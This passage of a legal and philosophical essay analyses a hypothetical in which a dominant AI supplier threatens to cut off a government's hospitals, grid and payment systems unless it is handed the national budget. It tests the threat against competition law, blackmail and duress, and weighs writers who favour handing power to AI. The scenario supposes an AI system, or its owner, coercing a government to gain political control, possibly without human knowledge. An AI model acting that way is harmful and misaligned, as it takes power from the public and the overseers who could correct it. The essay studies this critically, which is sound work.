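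British courts must generally follow EU competition rulings from before 2021, so *Bronner* still guides them. They may take account of the Android Auto ruling but do not have to follow it. Both cases help businesses that want to compete, such as a software company that builds its product on a dominant AI model and then loses access. But the government wants to run hospitals, and the supplier is not trying to drive it out of a market.

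Its better argument is that it is already a customer. In *United Brands* (1978), the Court of Justice held that a dominant banana supplier had wrongly cut off a Danish distributor that had promoted a rival brand. The court said that a dominant firm cannot stop supplying a long-standing customer who follows normal commercial practice and places ordinary orders.

One of the Competition Act's examples of abuse also closely matches the supplier's demand. A dominant firm may not make contracts conditional on extra obligations that, by their nature or according to commercial usage, have no connection with the subject of the contract. The supplier is demanding power over a national budget, which has nothing to do with scheduling operations or balancing a grid.

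The supplier would answer that this example is mainly about tying, where a firm uses its strength in one product to sell another and so weakens its competitors. It could cite *Attheraces v British Horseracing Board* (2007). The Board controlled the data that bookmakers needed before each race, and threatened to stop supplying a broadcaster that would not pay its price. The trial judge found an abuse. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because competition law exists to protect competition and the final consumer, and a high price that only reduced a business customer's profits harmed neither.

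That case was about price, however, which judges find hard to assess. They could see much more easily that a demand for public authority is unconnected with a software contract. The supplier's power would harm the people who use the hospitals as well as the customer that pays for them. No court has applied the example to a demand for political power, so the outcome is uncertain, but this seems to be the government's best argument under existing legislation.

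A successful competition law claim would also change the analysis of duress. In the passage that the UK Supreme Court quoted, Edelman and Bant defend commercial threats only where competition law allows the threatened act. The government could then treat the ultimatum as a threat of unlawful action, and would largely avoid having to settle what Lord Hodge meant by "reprehensible".

### Large digital firms and consumers

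A competition case can take years, but the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA set rules in advance for a large digital firm that has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The rules can require the firm to trade on fair and reasonable terms, and the CMA can fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

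The CMA can use these powers only after it designates a firm for a particular digital activity. Its first designations, in October 2025, covered Google in general search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation included the AI-generated answers in Google's results but not its Gemini assistant. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry group had recommended that the CMA consider designating Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. If the CMA designated the supplier in the test case and required fair terms, a demand for control of the budget would be hard to defend.

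The same Act bans aggressive practices, so a trader must not use harassment, coercion or undue influence likely to make consumers take decisions they would not otherwise have taken. Undue influence here includes exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits someone's ability to make an informed decision. It does not require a relationship of trust or a threat to do anything unlawful.

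So Parliament has given consumers something close to the protection that judges refused to give Times Travel. A patient who paid for an AI health assistant could complain if the company threatened to switch it off during treatment unless she agreed to give it control of her savings. But a consumer is an individual acting mainly for purposes outside business, so neither a travel agency nor a government qualifies.

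### Rules for cloud and AI suppliers

Other recent legislation aims to make suppliers easier to replace. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. The contract cannot require more than two months' notice, and the provider must help move the customer's data and keep the service running during the move. The move should normally take no more than 30 days, though a provider that shows this is technically unfeasible can take up to seven months. From January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

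Many AI services run in the cloud and would fall under these rules. The rules would have helped a European government that started looking for another supplier early enough. But they give a customer the right to leave, and the government in the test case wants to stay. Data is also of little use without a system that can use it. The Data Act does not apply in the UK.

Financial regulators have gone further, because banks depend on a small number of technology companies. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank's contract for a critical service must require the supplier to keep providing the service for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. In November 2025 the EU's financial authorities named 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and put them under direct supervision.

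The UK has similar rules for suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. A supplier that the Treasury designates must plan for the end of its services, whatever the reason, and support an orderly transfer to somebody else. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, MPs on the Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

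In the test case, such rules could prevent the payment system from stopping suddenly when the contracts end. They would not force the supplier to renew, but having to help with an orderly exit would make its threat much weaker. The rules cover only finance, so the hospitals and the grid would have to rely on whatever exit terms their managers had negotiated.

### Changing the law before the deadline

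Unlike CTN and Times Travel, a government may also be able to make the refusal unlawful before the notice runs out. In April 2025, when the Chinese owner of British Steel was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, Parliament met on a Saturday and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 that day. Under the Act, ministers could order the company to keep the furnaces running and could take over the site if it refused.

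Ministers could act even faster under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. That can include disruption to health services or to supplies of money or energy. Ministers can use the regulations to requisition property. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and can last up to 30 days at a time.

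Parliament could easily pass an act within three months, but that may not be enough to keep the service running. Steelworkers at Scunthorpe knew how to run the furnaces and wanted to keep them going. But an AI supplier might have its models on servers abroad, along with the engineers who maintain them, and a British minister cannot requisition either. An order to continue the service would still make further refusal unlawful, so any agreement the supplier then extracted would be easier to undo.

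### Could the threat be blackmail?

Under section 21 of the Theft Act 1968, a person commits blackmail by making an unwarranted demand with menaces, with a view to gain or intent to cause loss. The maximum sentence is fourteen years. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way of reinforcing it.

Much of this would be easy to prove. Lord Wright said in *Thorne v Motor Trade Association* that menaces include a threat of any action detrimental or unpleasant to the person addressed, and a threat to shut down a country's hospitals certainly qualifies. A great deal of ordinary bargaining also involves menaces on that definition, but it is lawful because the people doing it think they are entitled to bargain that way.

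*Thorne* concerned the Motor Trade Association, which fixed the retail prices of cars and accessories and put traders who broke its rules on a stop list, so that other members would not deal with them. A trader could pay a fine to stay off the list. In 1926 the Court of Criminal Appeal had treated this kind of offer as a crime, but the Court of Appeal later took the opposite view. Hansard's *Thorne v Motor Trade Association* records a minister telling Parliament that the association's case was brought to settle the conflict. No trader was facing a fine.

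In *Thorne v Motor Trade Association*, the House of Lords decided that the practice was lawful. Lord Atkin said that someone who may lawfully injure another's business to further his own business interests may also offer to take money instead. But he required a legitimate purpose beyond getting the money, and warned that associations could commit a crime by abusing such rules. According to a published summary of the case, the decision might have been different if the fine had been extortionate.

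The minister saw no need for legislation, but Parliament changed its mind in 1956 and banned traders from enforcing prices collectively through stop lists. A threat that the highest court had approved became unlawful because lawmakers had come to disapprove of the policy behind it.

The AI supplier might fail Lord Atkin's test, because governing a country is hard to describe as furthering a software business. But *Thorne* concerned an older statute, under which the test was whether there was reasonable cause for the demand, whereas the test under the 1968 Act is what the defendant believed. In *R v Harvey* (1981), men who had paid £20,000 for cannabis that turned out to be fake kidnapped the seller's wife and child and threatened to kill them. The Court of Appeal said that nobody could believe a threat was proper if they knew it was a threat to commit a crime.

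A refusal to renew a contract is not a crime, so the supplier's directors could more plausibly say that they thought it was proper. They might sincerely believe that their system would spend public money better than ministers do, and that every company bargains by declining to renew contracts. If a jury thought they might have sincerely held these beliefs, it would have to acquit them. The test therefore protects directors with extreme but sincere views more than those who privately think their demand is improper. If the system had made the demand without anyone's knowledge, there might be no human belief to examine.

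The word "gain" creates another problem. Under section 21 of the Theft Act 1968, it does not matter what act the blackmailer demands, so signing away authority seems to count. But section 34 limits gain and loss to money or other property. In *R v Bevans* (1987), a man in severe pain pointed a gun at a doctor and demanded a morphine injection. This was blackmail, even though he wanted pain relief rather than profit, because morphine is property. Authority over a budget is not obviously property, and the money would still belong to the government.

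A prosecutor would therefore look for money the supplier expected to receive, such as payments it could direct to itself once it controlled spending. The case would be simpler if the supplier also demanded that the government drop its claim for last winter's blackouts. Avoiding those damages would count as gain, which includes keeping what one already has. A supplier that wanted only to govern would be safer, as it would be under Lord Burrows's test.

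If the supplier was acting for a foreign state, the National Security Act 2023 would be a better statute to prosecute under. The Act makes it a crime to use coercion, including a threat to cause financial loss, to interfere with the way people carry out public functions in the UK. The coercion must be for or on behalf of a foreign power, or intended to benefit one. The prosecutor would not need to prove a gain in money.

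A conviction would not automatically decide the contract case, because Lord Burrows wanted judges to put blackmail aside when they consider lawful act duress. But a judge who knew the directors had gone to prison for the demand would be unlikely to think it legitimate.

### What a union has to do first

Unions also stop essential services to get what they want, and *The Universe Sentinel* shows where the law limits their demands. The ship was a Liberian tanker with a mostly Asian crew on low wages. It reached Milford Haven in Wales on 17 July 1978, where the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) demanded better pay for the crew. When the tanker had unloaded, tugboat crews supporting the ITF refused to move it. On 28 July the owners paid $80,000 and signed the ITF's agreements, and the ship sailed the next day.

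Only $6,480 of that money, a contribution to a welfare fund for seafarers around the world, was still in dispute when the case reached the House of Lords. By three to two, the judges in *Universe Tankships Inc of Monrovia v International Transport Workers Federation* decided that the owners could recover it. The contribution had no real connection with the crew's terms of employment, so the statute that protects unions in trade disputes did not cover the ITF's demand for it.

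Lord Diplock imagined a union that demanded higher wages and also a donation to guerrillas in El Salvador. The employer could recover the donation even though the wage demand was legitimate, and even if the union had insisted on writing the donation into every sailor's contract. Lord Cross agreed that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment just by asking the employer to add a suitable term.

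The AI supplier does much the same thing when it puts authority over the budget into a software contract. But Lord Diplock's reasoning depends on a statute that lists the subjects on which unions may apply pressure, and there is no such list for companies.

A union needs protection because organising a strike usually means persuading workers to break their contracts, which would otherwise be a civil wrong. Section 219 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 removes liability for this if the union is acting in a trade dispute, holds a ballot and gives the employer notice. The latest changes took effect on 18 February 2026, according to the government's guidance, *Trade union law*, and unions have since had to give 10 days' notice. According to the *Repeal of the Trade Union Act 2016 factsheet*, the notice period used to be 14 days, and a successful ballot now lasts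 for 12 months. At least half of the members entitled to vote must still do so, although the TUC, which represents British unions, says the government is due to remove this requirement.

Parliament went further in 2023 with an act that let ministers set minimum service levels during strikes in services such as health and transport. Employers seldom used it, and Parliament repealed it on 18 December 2025, as Chronias explains in *Employment Rights Act 2025 essentials*. The act restricted only strikes, so it never applied to a company that declined to renew a contract.

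Workers also face a criminal rule that may not apply to suppliers. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, as passed, made it an offence to break a contract of service or hiring wilfully and maliciously, knowing that this would probably endanger life. A software contract probably does not count as one of service or hiring, and a supplier that waits until its contract has ended before cutting off the service does not break it.

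If hospital staff went on strike to gain control of the national budget, their union would lose its legal protection because the dispute would be political. An AI company can stop the same hospitals from operating, for the same reason, by withdrawing its service, and it needs no such protection. The law on strikes developed over more than a century of disputes about who may halt essential work and why, but Parliament has not yet debated that question for software.

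### What these rules would catch

The table assumes that the government is the UK's and that the supplier is dominant in its market.

| What the supplier does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Stops the service before the notice period ends | Unlawful, because it breaks the contract |
| Lets the contracts end on proper notice and asks for nothing | Probably lawful, though competition law may protect a long-standing customer |
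| Refuses to renew unless it gets authority over the budget | Breaks no duty to supply. It may be an abuse of dominance, because the condition is unconnected with the service. It is blackmail only if money or property is also in view and the directors lack the required beliefs |
| Also demands the waiver of a claim for damages | As above, but a prosecutor could more easily prove gain |
| Demands old debts from an insolvent company that runs hospitals | Unlawful under the Insolvency Act |
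| Uses its power to pressure individual patients who pay for its service | Probably a banned aggressive practice |
| Makes the demand on behalf of a foreign state | Possibly the crime of foreign interference |
| Refuses to continue after a new act orders it to | Unlawful, but hard to remedy if the servers and engineers are abroad |

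## Does a deal that survives the doctrine count as freely made?

A judge can refuse to set a contract aside even for someone who had no real choice about agreeing to it. So if the government in the test case went to court and lost, the judge would have decided only whether it could set the contract aside. The supplier would probably claim, wrongly, that the judge had confirmed the government's free consent.

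This happened to Times Travel, which lost only because the judges did not think the pressure was illegitimate.

### Why judges stopped asking about the will

The older theory that duress overbears the victim's will would have helped the supplier, because under it, a failed plea of duress might well mean that the person who signed had agreed freely.

People under threat often decide quite carefully what to do. In *Lynch v DPP for Northern Ireland* (1975), a criminal case, a man said he had driven gunmen to a garage, where they killed a policeman, because he feared they would shoot him if he refused. Lord Simon explained that someone in this position still intends to do what he does, and that duress deflects his will without destroying it. In 1982 the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah criticised judges in contract cases for relying on the theory that duress destroys the will, which the House of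 Lords had already rejected in *Lynch*.

Lord Scarman had used that theory in *Pao On*. In *The Universe Sentinel* he still spoke of compulsion of the will, but he described the victim as submitting intentionally after seeing no other practical choice. Garske traces a similar change in Australia, where the High Court held in 2017 that a victim of duress need not have lost all free agency.

A serious threat can make giving in the rational choice. Justice Holmes of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1918 that choosing the lesser of two evils is always in the interest of someone under duress. A minister might spend three months taking advice, compare losing the budget with losing the hospitals' systems, and then sign. Under the old theory, that careful judgement would have counted against the government's claim of duress.

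Lord Diplock's explanation in *The Universe Sentinel*, which Lord Burrows quoted in the UK Supreme Court, fits such a decision better. The victim may know the precise terms of the contract and understand why the other party wants them, but can still withdraw if the pressure was illegitimate. When a plea fails on this ground, the court has decided only that the pressure was not illegitimate.

The supplier could answer that free consent requires nothing more. Many philosophers think pressure invalidates consent only if it is wrongful. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* contrasts an employer who threatens to fire a worker for neglecting her duties with one who threatens to fire her for refusing sex. Only the second employer's pressure seems coercive. If a court calls the AI supplier's pressure legitimate, perhaps the government consented as freely as a worker who starts doing her job properly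 after a warning.

But English judges can call pressure legitimate without finding it morally acceptable. Lord Hodge accepted that the law leaves much objectionable conduct unchecked, and his reasons concerned trade and the proper role of judges. Most of those reasons apply poorly to the transfer of a national budget.

### Do the courts' reasons apply?

Judges want traders to know, when they sign, whether a contract will stand. A large firm that signs thousands of contracts a year cannot investigate how much pressure each customer was under. But a government would hand over its budget once, if ever, and no market depends on making such deals easy.

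Lenders, public employees and contractors would still need to know whose payment instructions are valid. But a court could return control of the budget to the government while protecting payments already made. Lenders already cope with elections, which can change who controls the budget every few years.

Lord Hodge was also concerned that businesses would have less reason to settle disputes if the other side could easily reopen the settlement. In the simplest version of the test case, though, there is no dispute to settle. A rule against extracting public authority would not affect governments' routine settlements of ordinary claims.

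Deference to Parliament is a stronger reason, but it makes sense only if lawmakers are free to act. In the test case, the supplier is threatening a government that normally commands a majority in Parliament, and members know that the hospitals may lose their systems if they vote against the supplier's wishes. If members do nothing for three months, it may be because they are afraid, not because they approve of the deal.

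Birks's objection to waiting for Parliament is also more serious when a supplier has used its threat to gain control of the budget. The supplier then controls the funding of the regulators who might restrain it and has power over Parliament's own plans.

The position changes if Parliament votes for the transfer, because English courts do not examine how Parliament came to pass legislation. In *Pickin v British Railways Board* (1974), a landowner alleged that the Board had misled Parliament to obtain a private act, and the House of Lords refused to investigate. An English court would likewise not set aside an act giving the supplier control of the budget, even if the supplier had frightened members of Parliament into passing it. A later Parliament could repeal the act, but its members might be just as afraid of the supplier.

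Judges are also reluctant to undo contracts that competition law allows. But Parliament wrote competition law to deal with markets, and nothing in it suggests that lawmakers considered whether a dominant company may demand the power to govern. So a court that set the transfer aside would not be contradicting a choice Parliament had made.

The worry that judges will impose their own morality applies here too, because deciding who may control public spending is more political than deciding whether an airline bargained too hard. But only the victim can set a contract aside for duress, so a judge would consider the question only if the government wanted its authority back. A judge who returned it would be giving spending decisions back to people whom voters can remove.

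### Is refusing to help a threat?

Philosophers have approached free consent by asking how threats differ from offers. Kiener describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. The difficulty is choosing what to compare the proposal with, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick called the baseline in 1969. The baseline could be what people normally expect to happen or what morality requires.

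Suppose a boatman finds a stranger drowning and will rescue him only if the stranger promises to pay $10,000. This looks like an offer, because the stranger would drown without the boatman. But if the boatman has a moral duty to rescue him for free, the boatman is threatening to leave the stranger worse off than he should be.

Nozick also imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning. One day the owner promises not to beat him the next morning if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick's solution was to judge the proposal against whichever of these two courses of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the owner is threatening him.

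Another of Nozick's examples is closer to the test case. A drug dealer refuses to sell to a regular customer at the usual price and will supply him only if the customer beats somebody up. Nozick called this a threat because the customer could normally expect to buy the drug. If the usual dealer had been arrested and a stranger made the same proposal, it would be an offer.

The AI supplier resembles the regular dealer. If it has renewed its contracts at a market price for ten years, the government expects another renewal and would prefer one, so Nozick would probably call the ultimatum a threat. If the old supplier had collapsed and a new one demanded the same authority, the demand would be an offer, although the patients would be in just as much danger.

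The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to using normal expectations as the baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives his example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. The AI supplier could say that it has raised its price too. Frankfurt's example is a good reason not to treat every disappointed expectation as a threat, but the supplier is asking for something that was never part of the trade, like the dealer who wants his customer to beat someone up instead of paying.

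### What is the government entitled to?

Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion appeared in 1987, compared a proposal with what the recipient is entitled to. On this view, the answer in the test case depends on whether the supplier owes the hospitals anything after its contracts end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* shows why this is hard to settle. Throwing someone overboard violates her rights, but it is less clear that refusing her an easy rescue does.

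A supplier would be making a threat if it had a moral duty to keep the service running, at a fair price, until somebody else could take over safely. Without that duty, it would be making an offer, however desperate the government was. The duty seems plausible for a company that encouraged a country to shut down its other systems, but it is harder to justify for one that repeatedly warned the government to keep a backup.

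Wertheimer's theory has a second requirement, which Kiener explains: pressure counts as coercion only if the victim is morally entitled to give in. Someone who is told to kill a person or have their flowers trampled is not coerced into killing, because nobody may kill to save their flowers. Ministers hold the budget on behalf of the public, and it is doubtful that they may give it away permanently, even to keep hospitals open. If they may not, the supplier has not coerced them in Wertheimer's sense. Their consent would still be defective, however, because the budget was not theirs to give away.

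Like Shmilovits, some philosophers look at whether the threat fits the demand, which avoids the question of a duty to rescue. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. The AI supplier's threat and demand are just as badly matched.

Others define coercion without any moral judgement. Serena Olsaretti asks whether a threat would leave someone unacceptably worse off, judged by an objective list of needs. Scott Anderson looks at whether one person uses a large difference in power to restrict what another can do. The test case would probably count as coercion under both definitions. But so would a police officer telling a gunman to drop his weapon, so the definitions do not settle whether consent is valid. Kiener notes that defenders of these definitions often admit this.

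### All bargaining as pressure

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that ordinary bargaining is full of coercion. He was reviewing a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to prevent private compulsion but otherwise mostly leave the market alone.

Hale began with a customer who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts because the law forbids him to eat them without the owner's permission. A worker with no property is in a harder position. He needs food, but other people own all the food and farmland, so he must accept some employer's terms or starve. Employers are under pressure too, because workers can withhold their labour. Hale described income as the price people receive for not using their coercive weapons.

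He did not think that calling an act coercive condemned it. He wanted to avoid a circular argument in which people call pressure coercive because they disapprove of it, then disapprove of it because it is coercive.

On Hale's account, the AI supplier owes much of its power to the state. It can withhold its system because the law protects its software, its servers and its freedom to turn customers away. The government also has power over the supplier, since it can change the law or stop paying, but these measures may not work before the hospitals lose the service.

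In *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty*, Hale (1943) pointed out that "[e]ven a slave makes a choice." He also criticised judges for treating a refusal to act as harmless, because refusing to buy, sell or employ is one of the most effective ways to coerce people. In 1928 an American court held that a record company needed no justification for cutting off a retailer to put pressure on it, but workers who agreed to strike together often had to justify their purpose. A company's officers also acted together, but the law treated the company as a single person.

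Hale described another case that gives the government more support. Anyone who holds a cheque may present it for payment. In *American Bank & Trust Co. v Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta* (1921), some country banks alleged that the Reserve Bank was saving up their cheques to present them all at once. They said this would force them to join the Federal Reserve system or keep so much cash in their vaults that they would go out of business.

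The banks alleged a plan to use an ordinary commercial right, the right to present cheques, to bring independent institutions into a larger system of control. The US Supreme Court held that this would be unlawful if the banks could prove it, which they later failed to do. Holmes wrote that the general right to present cheques was not enough, and that the court had to consider whether the ulterior purpose justified the harm. The AI supplier is using its right not to renew for a similar purpose.

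Hale's argument shows that a lawful refusal to deal can leave the other side with very little freedom. But a judge cannot use it to decide which bargains to undo, because the buyer of peanuts is under pressure too. To distinguish him from the government, the judge has to consider how bad the alternatives are and what the stronger party gains.

### Does it matter who created the dependence?

David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) argues, against Nozick, that coercion is not an essentially moral concept. Zimmerman thought even an offer could coerce someone if the person making it had actively kept them from something better. Kiener gives the example of someone who offers a worker a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere.

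By this standard, the AI supplier's proposal would be coercive if the supplier had lied about a replacement or bought up its rivals to close them down, but not if it had become indispensable only by doing good work.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought an offer could be coercive even if the person making it did not cause the problem it would solve. He imagined a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. Feinberg called this offer coercive because it leaves the mother with no acceptable alternative.

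Zimmerman's test is more useful for deciding how much to blame the supplier, and Feinberg's for deciding how free the government was. A minister who must sign or let patients die has the same choice whether the supplier caused the emergency or merely took advantage of it.

The supplier could reply that the government chose to depend on it. David Hume considered a similar argument in 1748, that people consent to a government by remaining in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and must obey the captain or jump into the sea. The government in the test case had a better choice than Hume's passenger, because it could have refused the first contract. But in signing that contract it agreed only to buy software, not to let the supplier govern.

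### The case for a peaceful transfer

Some writers think a peaceful transfer of power to AI systems could be acceptable, or even desirable. They would object much less to AI systems gaining power gradually through legal rights and voluntary trade than to systems seizing it by force.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), argued that people should care less about what robots want than about sharing a system of law with them. He thought that when robots become vastly more capable than people, humans will be like retirees choosing a country to live in. They will have few skills to sell, so they will mainly need neighbours who respect their property.

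Matthew Barnett compares the fear of replacement to the way a hunter-gatherer tribe might have seen farming as a threat to everything that mattered, although the world was much larger than the tribe. He predicts that people and AI systems will live together peacefully.

Salib and Goldstein's (2026) case for AI rights depends on many small, repeated trades, so it offers little support for one enormous deal that lets the stronger side dictate the terms of all later deals.

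*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), goes further and argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. Such systems could be wiser, kinder and faster than any human government. They might also avoid the kind of terrible moral mistakes past societies made, and take better care of digital minds, which could one day vastly outnumber people.

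Bentham's Bulldog thinks that letting AI systems make political decisions need not be undemocratic. Voters already let representatives decide for them, and each generation eventually hands control to the next. On this view, it is also plausible that the quality of political decisions matters, rather than who makes them. A defender of the supplier could argue that its system would spend the health budget better than ministers do, and that a court that set the deal aside would be sacrificing patients to protect politicians.

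But Bentham's Bulldog thinks people should first have strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, such as good behavior when they could get away with behaving badly, and that the systems should also have done well at less important decisions, such as running a company. A system that threatens to shut down hospitals to get its way has given people a reason not to trust it. If the system's owner is behind the threat, the danger is a power grab by a company, which Bentham's Bulldog also wants to prevent.

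Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that agreements made out of fear can be binding. He thought people set up governments and gave them power because they feared one another, so if fear cancelled consent, no government could claim to have its people's consent.

Modern governments sometimes give up power under severe pressure too. In summer 2015, Greece's banks closed after the European Central Bank refused to increase emergency lending to them. Voters rejected one set of creditors' terms in a referendum, but about a week later the government accepted another harsh set in return for a new rescue. It promised to agree relevant draft laws with its creditors before putting them to parliament. Greece had very little choice, but it treated the agreement as binding.

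### Why dependence can empty consent

The best reply is that consent means little when nobody could have refused. If people can bear the consequences of refusing, their agreement is some evidence that a deal is good for them, and their refusal can stop a bad one. The government in the test case would have signed whether the system was wise or tyrannical, so its signature isn't evidence either way about whether people want the system to govern.

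Dependence also makes the decision hard to reverse. Voters can remove their representatives, and Greece left its last rescue programme in 2018. But a supplier that controls the budget and can still switch off the hospitals could harm a country as much for taking power back as for refusing to hand it over. Hanson's retirees would face a similar danger, since their property would be safe while their neighbours obeyed the law, but the retirees might be unable to enforce it.

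A series of lawful steps can also produce a result that the people affected never accepted. Suppose AI companies bought farmland at market prices and used it for other purposes until a country could no longer feed itself. The farmers might have sold willingly, but the people who went hungry would not have agreed to the sales. Patients and taxpayers in the test case are in a similar position because they are not parties to the contract.

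Hobbes thought that even a promise to pay a thief was binding until the civil law released the person who made it. The law of duress now provides that kind of release, so his argument gives the supplier no reason to keep the doctrine narrow.

People could still freely consent to giving an AI system more authority. Its supporters could ask voters for that authority while the hospitals still had a working backup, and accept a refusal without withdrawing the service.
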